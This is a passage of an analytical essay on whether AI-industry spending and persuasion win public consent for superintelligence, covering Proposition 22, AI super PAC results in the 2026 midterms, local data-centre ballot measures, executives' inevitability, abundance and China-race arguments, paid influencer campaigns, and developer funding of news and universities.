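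Waiting time matters because Proposition 22 guarantees 120% of the minimum wage only for "engaged" time, between accepting a job and finishing it. If a driver is logged in for three hours and engaged for two, the guarantee at the 2020 rate of $15.60 an hour is $31.20, plus 30 cents for each engaged mile. Before the mileage payment, that is $10.40 for each hour logged in, less than the $13 minimum wage that applied to employees of larger companies. A busy driver could earn well above the guarantee.

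Later studies disagreed about how much drivers earned. The companies' coalition paid UC Riverside researchers for a study of 1.37 million drivers, which put earnings at $34.46 an hour in 2021. That figure includes tips, leaves out waiting time and subtracts nothing for the car. Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' group that had campaigned against the measure, backed a study of 21 volunteers that arrived at $6.20 after deducting car expenses and the cost of the benefits an employee would have had. Before those deductions the figure was $26.30, so they account for most of the gap between the two studies. A voter who read only one side's research could have seen an estimate more than five times the other side's.

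### Does money win ballot measures?

Proposition 22 is one case, and people remember it because the companies won. For years the academic consensus was that money could not buy a yes vote. *The Effectiveness of Money in Ballot Measure Campaigns* (Stratmann, 2005) recounts that the political scientist Elisabeth Gerber found the evidence so weak that she rejected the allegation that economic interest groups were buying ballot measures. If money had any effect, it seemed to help a measure's opponents, which makes sense because unsure voters tend to vote no.

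Campaigners decide how much to spend after looking at their chances. One measure might start at 65% in the polls and pass with hardly any spending, while another starts at 40% and loses with 49% after its sponsors spend $50 million. Someone who compared only spending and results would conclude that money loses elections, even if the $50 million had won over nine voters in every hundred.

Two later studies tried to deal with this. Stratmann (2006), in *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition?*, accounted for strategic spending and found that money worked about as well for supporters as for opponents. De Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser, in *Financing Direct Democracy*, examined California measures from 1976 to 2004 with instrumental variables. This method finds something that affects the vote only by changing how much a side spends, then uses only the spending differences it explains.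 They found strong effects in both directions, and early polls on some of the measures supported this. I think the later view is more credible, because the older comparisons had an obvious flaw. But the instrumental-variables results are reliable only if the instrument has no other effect on the vote, and none of these elections involved messages inside an app.

It is still hard to say how many votes the $205 million won, because the rise from 39% in a September poll to 58% in the final vote does not measure the campaign's effect. The Berkeley polls showed 39% in favour and 36% against in September, then 46% to 42% in late October. Among voters who had made up their minds, support was about 52% both times. To reach 58%, the yes side would have needed nearly every remaining undecided voter, or a late wave of converts. The Berkeley polls may also have been too low, since an Ipsos poll of Californian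 adults in early October put support at 62%. And the companies had begun spending long before September. According to the California Secretary of State's *Proposition 022* (2020), they contributed $70 million on 4 September alone, days before the first of those two Berkeley polls.

DiCamillo gave another reason for the late swing. Undecided voters usually vote no on ballot measures to keep things as they are, but on Proposition 22 a yes vote kept drivers as contractors, while voting no risked changing a familiar service.

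### What an AI developer could copy

An AI developer would have a better way to reach voters than Uber had. Uber could show its riders a notice, but anyone who doubted it had to look elsewhere for answers. Voters who doubt an AI developer's claims may take their questions to the developer's own assistant. That could help them. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly assigned Californians in 2024 to use either a chatbot supplied with the official voter guide or an ordinary digital guide, and the chatbot improved their ability to answer in-depth questions about the ballot measures. But the researchers had no stake in those measures, and they chose what the chatbot could draw on. In a vote on superintelligence, a developer with a stake in the result would make that choice.

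Developers could also try to mobilise their users, as Uber and Lyft did with their drivers, more than 120,000 of whom signed up to support the campaign. But using a product doesn't necessarily make people vote for its maker. In San Francisco, where both companies have their headquarters, 60% of voters opposed Proposition 22, while 70% supported it in the rural counties of Shasta and Glenn, far from the apps' biggest markets. San Francisco is a liberal city where many residents blamed tech companies for its problems, so the result doesn't show that using the apps turned people against them. It does suggest that having many users helps a company win a public vote less than might be expected.

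Other parts of the case apply poorly to superintelligence. Many Californians had taken an Uber and could picture life with or without it, and the question was about one group's terms of employment. Voters could also repeal Proposition 22 at a later election if they regretted it. In a vote on superintelligence, they would have no such experience to draw on and might not be able to reverse the result.

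The advantage of the status quo could also help either side. If a prohibition were already in force, developers would be asking voters to approve a drastic change, and hesitant voters would tend to refuse. If the ballot asked whether to impose a prohibition, hesitant voters would be more likely to side with developers, who would be defending things as they are. Developers would therefore have good reason to fight a ban before it passes.

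## Has the AI industry's political spending moved voters?

The AI industry began spending on US politics well before any ban was close to passing. Two rival networks, funded largely by tech money, spent at least $117 million between them on the 2026 midterm elections. Such spending can change voters' minds about AI, help friendly candidates win party primaries, or make legislators afraid of becoming the next target. Only the first would amount to public buy-in, but donors may not need it if legislators decide whether to permit superintelligence.

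### The two networks

Leading the Future is a super PAC that wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. It launched in August 2025 as a $100 million effort to support AI-friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back, Fortune (2025) reported. Its main donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who invest heavily in AI. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

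The network supports Democrats through one committee, Think Big, and Republicans through another, American Mission. Citation Needed, a project that tracks tech money in politics, traces this design to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which shares a strategist with Leading the Future. The network also includes Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

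Public First, which supports stricter regulation, launched a few months later to counter Leading the Future and has much the same structure. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, has ties to three super PACs, one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbot, announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit in February 2026. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while AI policy took shape, according to WYSU (2026). Scripps News (2026) later put the nonprofit's total at $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to the network.

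According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending the company's money on elections, though it is unclear whether this condition covered all of Anthropic's gifts. In the second quarter of 2026, the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, its super PAC for Democrats. That money could have come from other donors, who gave about $40 million. But the condition doesn't fully separate Anthropic's gifts from election spending, because if Anthropic pays for the group's other work, the group can put more of its remaining money into elections.

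Neither network makes its funding very clear to voters. A voter who saw an advertisement from "American Mission" or "Jobs and Democracy PAC" could not have guessed from the name that AI money paid for it, and few voters look up federal filings.

### Why 41 wins out of 48 prove little

NDTV Profit published the most complete results for the two networks a few days after the election.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
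|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48, with two races not yet called | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats and would probably have won anyway, which may explain why the group seems to have got far more for less money. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance should expect 42 winners even if its money has no effect. A high win rate may therefore show only that a group is good at picking winners. Measuring the effect of the money would require comparing these candidates with similar ones who didn't receive any.

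Sledge analyzed federal records and found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. He published the analysis five days before the vote, so the figure excludes any last-minute spending. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Since the two networks take opposite positions on regulation, these losses probably had more to do with the national swing against Republicans than with AI policy.

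The AI industry spent more on the South Carolina Senate race than on any other competitive general election. American Mission and Building the Future, a newer super PAC with close links to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham, although NDTV Profit puts the figure at just over $4.1 million. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Donald Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024.

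This was an embarrassing defeat, but it doesn't prove the money was useless. Democrats also gained Senate seats in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, all of which Trump had won by double digits, according to The Nation's *8 Takeaways From Progressives’ Biggest Night in a Generation*. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Building the Future arrived only in the final weeks, as the seat looked increasingly vulnerable. As with ballot measures, the losing side may have spent heavily because it was already in trouble, and Graham might have lost by more without the help.

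### Did voters come to like AI?

Voters' opinion of AI got worse during the campaign. By Election Day, two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit. So there is no sign that the industry's spending won the public over.

However, much of the spending wasn't meant to do that. Before the Texas primary in March, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called the congressional candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" (The Texas Tribune, 2026). It didn't explicitly mention AI, and came closest when it referred to Gober's support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". A voter it won over would have formed a new opinion of Gober but probably not of AI. If Gober later voted to allow superintelligence, nobody could fairly claim that his supporters had agreed to it.

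Ohio came closer to a direct test. Build American AI spent heavily there, including at least $2.54 million on television, according to an analysis cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Sherrod Brown, who called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers" in an advertisement, won the Senate race by about five points. Towns across the state also voted to restrict data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI systems run on. These results are consistent with the spending having failed, but there was no control group, so nobody knows how Ohio would have voted without it.

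AI was also only one of many issues. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reported that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but voters most often picked the economy as their most important issue, followed by the state of democracy. Most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, even though a Republican president was promoting data centres.

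That makes an election a poor measure of public buy-in. A party could win a majority in Congress, permit superintelligence, and claim a mandate from voters who disliked the idea but cared more about grocery prices. Opponents could likewise win on grocery prices and claim a mandate for a permanent ban.

### Who survives a primary

Advertising money should go further in a primary than in a general election, because the candidates are often little known and voters can't choose between them by party. In a safe seat, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries because it considered them a better place to build name recognition and shape candidates' approach to AI.

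Some of this spending may have worked. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* lists victories that the super PAC's network claimed in Texas, Illinois and North Carolina. The winners included the Illinois Democrat Melissa Bean, on whom the network spent more than $1 million, and the North Carolina Republican Laurie Buckhout, who beat a crowded field. But a group's list of its own successes is subject to the same doubts as its win rate, and a primary victory doesn't always lead to office, as Buckhout's loss in November showed.

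The most expensive race was the June primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a Democratic state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's count from federal records is slightly lower, at $21.3 million for both sides, or about two-fifths of what the two networks spent on primaries.

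Bores lost even though he had almost twice as much AI money behind him as against him, so the result did not simply follow outside spending. The attacks may have hurt him more than the support helped, or he might have lost without either. A critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result, and guessed that the group knew it wasn't responsible. The group may also have stayed quiet out of tact, since the fight had made it unpopular.

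The industry's donors may have helped keep one critic out of Congress, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

The race also cost Leading the Future donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation. He had already given the same amount earlier in the year. In October Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Stan reports that in the same month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

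### What legislators fear

Political spending can influence legislators even if it doesn't change how anyone in the electorate votes. Fairshake built up a huge fund, used it to punish a few candidates who opposed its preferred rules, and supported friendly ones in both parties. A state legislator who watched a group spend $8 million against Bores might drop an AI bill to avoid the same treatment. A group could have this effect just by announcing its budget. In April 2026 Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

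It is hard to tell how often this happens because nobody records the bills that legislators were too afraid to introduce. Before the election, Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a nonpartisan campaign finance group, told Scripps News that the spending would produce results once the new Congress met. He may be right, but legislators now also have a reason to fear voters. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said after the election that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of angering voters than of pro-AI spending, according to NDTV Profit.

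In a special election in Independence, Missouri, voters removed John Perkins, a councillor who had supported tax breaks worth more than $6 billion for an AI data centre. Tom's Hardware's *Almost 70% of voters in Missouri city vote to recall council member* reports that 68% voted against him on a turnout of 11.5%. About 1,100 people therefore voted to remove him, or 8% of registered voters in his area. Two others who had backed the tax breaks had already lost their elections. Politicians elsewhere may well take the result as a warning, despite the low turnout.

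Supporting a candidate doesn't guarantee that they will support the group's positions either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, but he publicly supported state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails".

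But the group may not need many loyal legislators. After the election its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 of the 100 senators can block it. That threshold helps developers while superintelligence remains legal, but if it were banned, they would need 60 votes to lift the ban.

### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states also decided local measures on data centres. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 such measures and reports that voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40.

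Other totals differ, mainly because people count different things:

- Redbud Consulting, a firm that tracks ballot measures, found 45 measures, of which 44 went against data centres.
- Ballotpedia listed at least 50 measures for the whole of 2026, according to Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*. Voters had decided 47 of them by 4 November, and 46 results favoured limits.
- Ruddock counts thirteen states where data centres went to a direct vote, rather than ten, and links to Ballotpedia's list for the year.

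Trackers also have to interpret which side a result favours. Ballotpedia (2026) counts a vote as favouring limits if people approve a restriction or reject a proposal that would have helped developers. Some measures never mention data centres but would apply to them along with other large projects, so each tracker has to decide whether to include them. The industry still has only one win in all of these counts.

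"Restriction" also covers a wide range of policies. Many measures applied only to data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, or only paused approvals temporarily, for example for 180 days. Despite its title, The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counted at least six localities that voted for outright bans. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. Uber and Lyft made Proposition 22 hard to undo in a similar way, so both companies and data-centre opponents have tried to protect their victories from later legislators.

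The industry's one success was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people where a $3 billion data centre was already under construction. Residents voted 325 to 105 against a measure that would have required independent reviews and public hearings for future large projects, according to Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*. The mayor said the vote wasn't a referendum on data centres, since the measure covered any large business, and that some of its requirements would have cost too much for a small town.

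Harwood is a better example of how local officials can shape a vote than of public enthusiasm for AI. The mayor had signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer, and construction began 21 days after the project was announced, so residents had little chance to refuse it first. The mayor and the chamber of commerce then urged residents to reject the measure. A councillor warned that the developer might respond to a yes vote by trying to remove its site from the town, which could cost Harwood tax revenue. The measure's main supporter, Michael Swartz, paid for his campaign himself. He told The Straits Times, in *US midterms*, that the town had worded the question so badly that "even I would've voted no", though as the losing campaigner he had reason to blame the wording.

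Two more votes on data centres were due in December. Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, were to decide on 1 December whether to authorise up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre campus, according to *Arkansas voters face a $55 billion decision over a massive data center* (Ghost, 2026). The other vote, in North Dakota, was due on 15 December.

The November results don't prove that money can't beat public anger, partly because the reported spending gap is hard to verify. Data Center Resistance, a group that campaigns against data centres, claimed that tech companies and their allies had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1 nationwide, and Mother Jones reported the claim without a breakdown. The group had an interest in a large ratio because it was celebrating a victory over richer opponents. Checking the ratio would require collecting campaign filings from dozens of towns and counties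 and leaving out money spent on candidates. If the ratio includes national spending on congressional races, it is very weak evidence of what voters in any one town saw.

### Why a vote on a building is weak evidence about superintelligence

The data centre votes partly reflect opinion about AI. In the CBS News exit poll, people who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. But the measures concerned electricity, water, noise and land. A voter who wants superintelligence built as soon as possible could still vote against a data centre at the end of their road, and one who fears superintelligence could approve the building for its tax revenue.

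The places that voted were also not a random sample of the country. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, according to Mother Jones, so they came from communities where residents cared enough to organise. Several Ohio measures passed with more than 70% of the vote. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a statewide Ohio Northern University poll in which 55% of adults opposed data centres in their communities. The comparison is rough, because a poll of adults and a vote on a specific rule measure different things, but the gap is consistent with opposition being strongest in the towns that held votes.

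Companies could also reduce opposition to data centres without changing anyone's mind about superintelligence. Two days after the election, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure its data centres need. If power bills stop rising and towns start voting for data centres, developers may be tempted to present the votes as growing public support for AI, even though voters would only have agreed to host one on better terms.

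## Do claims of inevitability, abundance and a race with China win support?

OpenAI's promise to pay for its own electricity addresses a complaint about data centres. When AI executives and investors argue for superintelligence itself, they tend to make three broader claims: it is coming whatever anyone does, it will make people richer and healthier, and China will build it first if the United States hesitates. All three may be partly true, but they tend not to address whether superintelligence should be built at all.

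### Superintelligence as something already under way

Altman (2025) began *The Gentle Singularity* by writing, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. Altman argued that the hardest scientific discoveries are behind us, that AI now speeds up the research that leads to better AI, and that the money it earns pays for more computers to run it. He also expected people to adjust quickly, as they did after the industrial revolution, and to soon find each new wonder ordinary.

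These premises support a forecast that superintelligence will arrive if companies keep building and nobody stops them. They don't show that governments couldn't stop the companies, although the black hole metaphor suggests this. Altman wanted a public conversation about the "broad bounds" within which people use AI and about what society collectively wants from it. He wanted developers to solve the alignment problem first, by making AI systems reliably act on people's real long-term wishes. The next step in his plan is to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. The plan has no step in which the public decides whether it wants superintelligence.

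The choice is similarly narrow in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg's letter of July 2025. He wrote that superintelligence "is now in sight" and that its purpose is still an open question. He thought the rest of the decade would probably determine whether it empowers individuals or replaces large parts of society. Both futures include superintelligence, so a reader who dislikes the second can choose only the first, which is the one Meta promotes.

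Neither man used the word "inevitable" in these texts, but journalists added it. TechRadar wrote that Altman's essay reveals how AGI "is now inevitable". Jackson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is ‘Now in Sight’*, attributed to Zuckerberg the claim that AI will "inevitably" change society as much as farming did. The public may therefore hear the claim even when executives don't make it outright.

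Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) reports that Altman's essay had nearly 600,000 readers and criticises it for treating AI as "all upside". That criticism is a little unfair, since Altman predicted that whole classes of jobs would disappear and admitted that serious safety problems remain. Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thought Altman was trying to convince people that everything would be fine when, by default, it would not. Even a sympathetic newsletter, fasterplease, warned in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* that he was "hardly a disinterested observer".

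### How a forecast can help make itself true

Suppose 60 people in a town of 100 oppose superintelligence, and each will campaign against it only if they expect at least 40 others to join in. All 60 will campaign if they each expect 50 others to, but none will if they each expect only 10. Either way, events seem to confirm what they expected. Persuading them that resistance is hopeless can therefore end the resistance without changing anyone's opinion of superintelligence. A poll would still find 60% opposed, but legislators would hear from none of them.

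Companies can fall into the same pattern. A developer that expects its rivals to build superintelligence anyway has little reason to hold back, and its rivals will treat its progress as a reason to hurry. OpenAI is one of the few companies whose decisions affect whether Altman's forecast comes true.

Altman's defenders could reply that the forecast may be correct. Many companies and governments want more capable AI, and a ban would have to hold everywhere to work. If it couldn't, telling people they had a veto would mislead them, and they would lose years they could have spent preparing for the loss of their jobs.

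This is a good answer to the charge of lying, but it creates a problem for anyone who also claims consent. Public support counts as consent only if refusal remained possible, so a developer can't coherently say both that superintelligence is unstoppable and that the public has agreed to it. If refusal is possible but difficult, voters need to know how difficult. They would learn more about that from evidence on treaties and enforcement than from a chart of technical progress.

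Some executives have also undercut the claim of inevitability. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to pace the development of its most advanced systems, and OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules. Neither proposed abandoning superintelligence, but if companies or governments can choose a slower pace, technology alone doesn't set it. The industry's messages also differ, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a main donor to Leading the Future, which wants light regulation.

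### Abundance and the cost of waiting

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the most aggressive version of the abundance argument in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023). Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) quotes his vision of perpetual "material creation, growth, and abundance". 404 Media quotes his claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die whom AI could have saved "is a form of murder".

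It is plausible that AI will save lives and that slower development will delay this, but the argument leaves out any deaths caused by going ahead. If superintelligence would save a million lives a year, a five-year delay would mean 5 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 1,600.

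Those figures are invented, and someone who thinks a delay would do nothing for safety should side with Andreessen. The disagreement is about how dangerous superintelligence would be and whether extra time would help, and an accusation of murder settles neither question. Fortune (2023) reported that Andreessen had himself said a few months earlier that AI might lead to either a world without labour or an authoritarian one.

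Altman made a gentler version of the argument in a September 2025 post called *Abundant Intelligence*. He suggested that with 10 gigawatts of computing, about the output of ten large power stations, AI could "maybe" work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth. With too little computing power, he wrote, society would have to pick one, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build." He was open about his company's interest, calling more computing "the literal key to increasing revenue" in the same post. But he did not discuss whether narrower AI systems could find the same cure, which would let the public have it and still refuse superintelligence.

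The companies also promise conflicting futures. In Meta's letter, Zuckerberg criticises others in the industry who would automate all valuable work and leave humanity to "live on a dole of its output". He names nobody, but Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and society to become rich enough to consider new policies in response. Someone who supports superintelligence because of Zuckerberg's letter has agreed to one future, but whichever company succeeds may deliver a different one. The essays do not bind the companies to what they describe.

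### The race with China

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan (Lehane, 2025). They open with a line from President Trump about sustaining America's "global dominance". DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had recently released a model that rivalled American ones, and OpenAI took this as proof that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025) reports that the company urged the government to consider banning Chinese models.

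OpenAI also asked the government to treat training AI on copyrighted material as fair use, which under American law does not require the owner's permission. Lehane called this "a matter of national security", according to The Washington Times (2025). Without it, the company argued, "the race for AI is effectively over". In its public summary, OpenAI said people's freedom to benefit from AI needed protection from both autocratic powers and "layers of laws and bureaucracy". Readers could easily conclude that domestic regulation and foreign dictatorship were the same kind of threat.

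Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* points out that OpenAI and Meta both used DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before it became well known. That is a reason for suspicion, although a new rival can sometimes make an old proposal more sensible. In *OpenAI #11*, Zvi found OpenAI's position on copyright defensible but objected that the company had all but declared that authoritarians would conquer America unless it got its way.

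The race argument relies on at least three premises: that rules would slow American companies more than Chinese ones, that the country that finishes first would keep a decisive advantage, and that this country could control what it had built. The third matters most for superintelligence, because finishing first is an advantage only if people can control the result. If they can, who controls it is hugely important, and most Americans would understandably prefer that it not be the Chinese government.

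The race argument also draws attention away from an agreement under which neither country would build superintelligence. China might refuse to sign or might cheat. These are serious objections, but they are reasons to study how such an agreement could be verified. Support won this way is also conditional. A voter might favour building superintelligence before China does but oppose building it if China were willing to stop too. A poll that measured only approval would count this voter as a supporter without recording the condition.

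Andreessen was making the argument about China well before DeepSeek became famous. In highlights from his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* on buchman.co.il, he calls Chinese dominance of AI "the single greatest risk" of the technology. Three years later, a nonprofit tied to the super PAC he helps fund offered influencers money to say something similar.

### The influencer campaign

In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, had paid for a two-phase social media campaign. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* summarises her findings. In the first phase, lifestyle influencers praised American innovation. Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million Instagram followers, posted on 1 April that the country had to invest in American technology to remain a leader in innovation and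 job creation.

The second phase was about China. Marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 for each TikTok video. Build American AI could have bought at least 500 of these with what it spent on television in Ohio alone. In one suggested script, the influencer has just learned that China is trying hard to overtake the United States in AI. She worries that China could get her and her children's data and take American jobs, and says she is on America's side. The agencies also encouraged creators to deliver such messages while cooking or looking after children, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. Some creators turned the work down because they were uncomfortable with the focus on China or with putting politics into lifestyle videos.

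WIRED found that Strahle's post carried an advertising label but did not name the group that had paid for it, Build American AI, which is funded by AI investors. The Insider later found that someone had edited the post to name the group as a partner. Few people who saw the original are likely to have gone back to check.

Even with a label, an influencer who reads from the script that she has "just learned" something is presenting an agency's message as her own discovery. The claim about data is also doubtful, because China's access to an American family's data depends more on which apps the family uses and how well companies protect the data than on which country has the best AI.

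Leading the Future said that executives of OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz and Perplexity supported it. OpenAI replied that it had no corporate ties to the super PAC or the nonprofit and had given neither any funding or other support. Palantir also denied funding them. OpenAI's denial is compatible with Brockman giving his own money. The Tech Oversight Project, which criticises large tech companies, blurred the difference between company funding and executives' personal funding in its press release *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). The release also drew attention to the agencies' interest in "left-of-center" influencers.

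In November 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies, published Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, which revealed a larger set of campaigns. It identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to share mostly pro-industry articles. Their links passed through a tracking address used by Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays creators for each click or sign-up, so creators earn more from posts that get more clicks, whether or not the posts are accurate. Most of the posts did not mention payment, though one disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI.

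The tracking links are fairly good evidence that Urban Legend was involved, but they don't identify its clients, and the company declined to comment. Radauskas (2026) also cautioned in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* that there was no conclusive link to Nvidia, the chipmaker whose interests several of the campaigns served. Many of the articles attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", so one part of the industry may have been paying to damage another. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety position.

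One of the articles presented selling advanced Nvidia chips to China as a way to ensure "American AI dominance". Build American AI's script describes China's progress as a threat, yet these chips would help China progress. Someone could defend both positions, for example by arguing that sales keep China dependent on American technology. But if people can use the same slogan to argue for both holding China back and supplying it, a voter can accept the slogan without knowing which policy would work.

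Undisclosed deals with influencers are easy to arrange. NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) found in a sting operation before the midterms that 35% of TikTok influencers agreed to promote candidates for pay without disclosing it. The offers concerned candidates rather than AI, and influencers who agree may not post the video, but a campaign needs only a minority to accept.

### Have these claims worked?

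Polls offer little evidence that these claims have won public support. Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) presented the manifesto as a challenge to "the prevailing pessimistic narrative around technology", and many Americans were pessimistic about AI at the time. In an Ipsos poll that November, more than 70% of Americans favoured standards for testing the safety of AI, and in an earlier one 83% did not trust AI companies to develop it responsibly. Three years later, after the essays, submissions and influencer videos, most midterm voters expected AI to do more harm than good.

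These polls asked different questions of different groups, so they can't show a trend. Opinion might also have been worse without the industry's messages. Measuring the messages' effect would take a controlled experiment on each of the three claims. Ideally, one group in each experiment would read the claim together with an opponent's reply, because voters in a real campaign would probably hear both.

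The choice of poll question would matter as much as the choice of message. Few people would oppose safety standards that seemed to have no downside, so the Ipsos result doesn't show how much progress Americans would give up for them. Most people can agree that AI companies should put safety ahead of speed without thinking about China, but a question about whether America should slow down while China catches up already contains the race argument.

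Asking people whether they approve of superintelligence could also miss the main effect of the inevitability claim. People who read Altman's essay might dislike superintelligence as much as before but become less willing to vote against it, write to a legislator or support a ban. Researchers would need to ask separately whether people want it built and whether they think anyone could stop it. If only the second answer changed, the claim would have weakened opposition without producing any support.

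## Does developers' funding of news, universities and think tanks shape what people believe about AI?

Readers can allow for an executive's interests when he writes about superintelligence. They have less reason to be on guard with a news report or a university study, although developers help pay for some of those. There is good evidence that industry money affects what researchers report about drugs and tobacco, but much less evidence that it affects what they report about AI.

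### What developers pay for

In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, an online talk show about technology with 11 employees and roughly 70,000 viewers per show. Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) reported a price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. The show reports to Chris Lehane, the executive behind OpenAI's 2025 proposals to the White House. It is closing its advertising business, which earned $5 million in 2025 and was on track for $30 million in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s OpenAI just bought popular talk show TBPN*. That frees the hosts from pleasing advertisers but probably leaves them dependent on OpenAI for money.

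Licensing deals, in which a developer pays a publisher to use its articles to train AI systems or answer users' questions, are more common than purchases. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, signed with OpenAI in May 2024 for a reported $250 million over five years, according to GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI*. It later signed with Meta for up to $50 million a year, Press Gazette reported. CNN joined Google's News AI programme in October 2026. Katz (2026) noted in *AI Is Paying for News, but at What Price?* that more than 400 publications take part.

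A publisher can sell a licence to a company it dislikes. But the deals expire, and some include more than cash. In *Enhancing news in ChatGPT with The Atlantic*, OpenAI promised the magazine's product team "privileged access" to its technology.

Developers also give smaller sums as grants. In 2023 OpenAI promised the American Journalism Project, which supports local news, $5 million in cash and up to $5 million in credits for its AI systems. The project then made 13 grants of $25,000 to $200,000, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Universities get similar mixtures of money and computing, for example through OpenAI's NextGenAI programme. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes a $20 million research programme on fairness in AI that Amazon funded with the US government's National Science Foundation.

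Donations to think tanks and other policy groups are the hardest to trace, because the donors can usually stay anonymous. Tech companies seem to think such money matters when a rival gives it. Google dismissed criticism from a watchdog, the Campaign for Accountability, on the grounds that the group got money from Oracle, which stood to gain from hurting Google.

### Influence without instructions

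Most of the ways money could shape what people learn about AI don't require instructions from funders, though funders sometimes do give direct orders. Leaked documents show that Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some research.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose views already suit it and then leaves them alone. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, half study how people misuse AI, half study whether companies can control it, and each publishes two papers a year. If a developer funds 20 of the misuse researchers and they each publish four papers instead, misuse goes from 50% of the papers to 58%, even though nobody has changed their mind or written anything false. The funded researchers are also more likely to win promotions,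 edit journals and train students, so the imbalance can grow.

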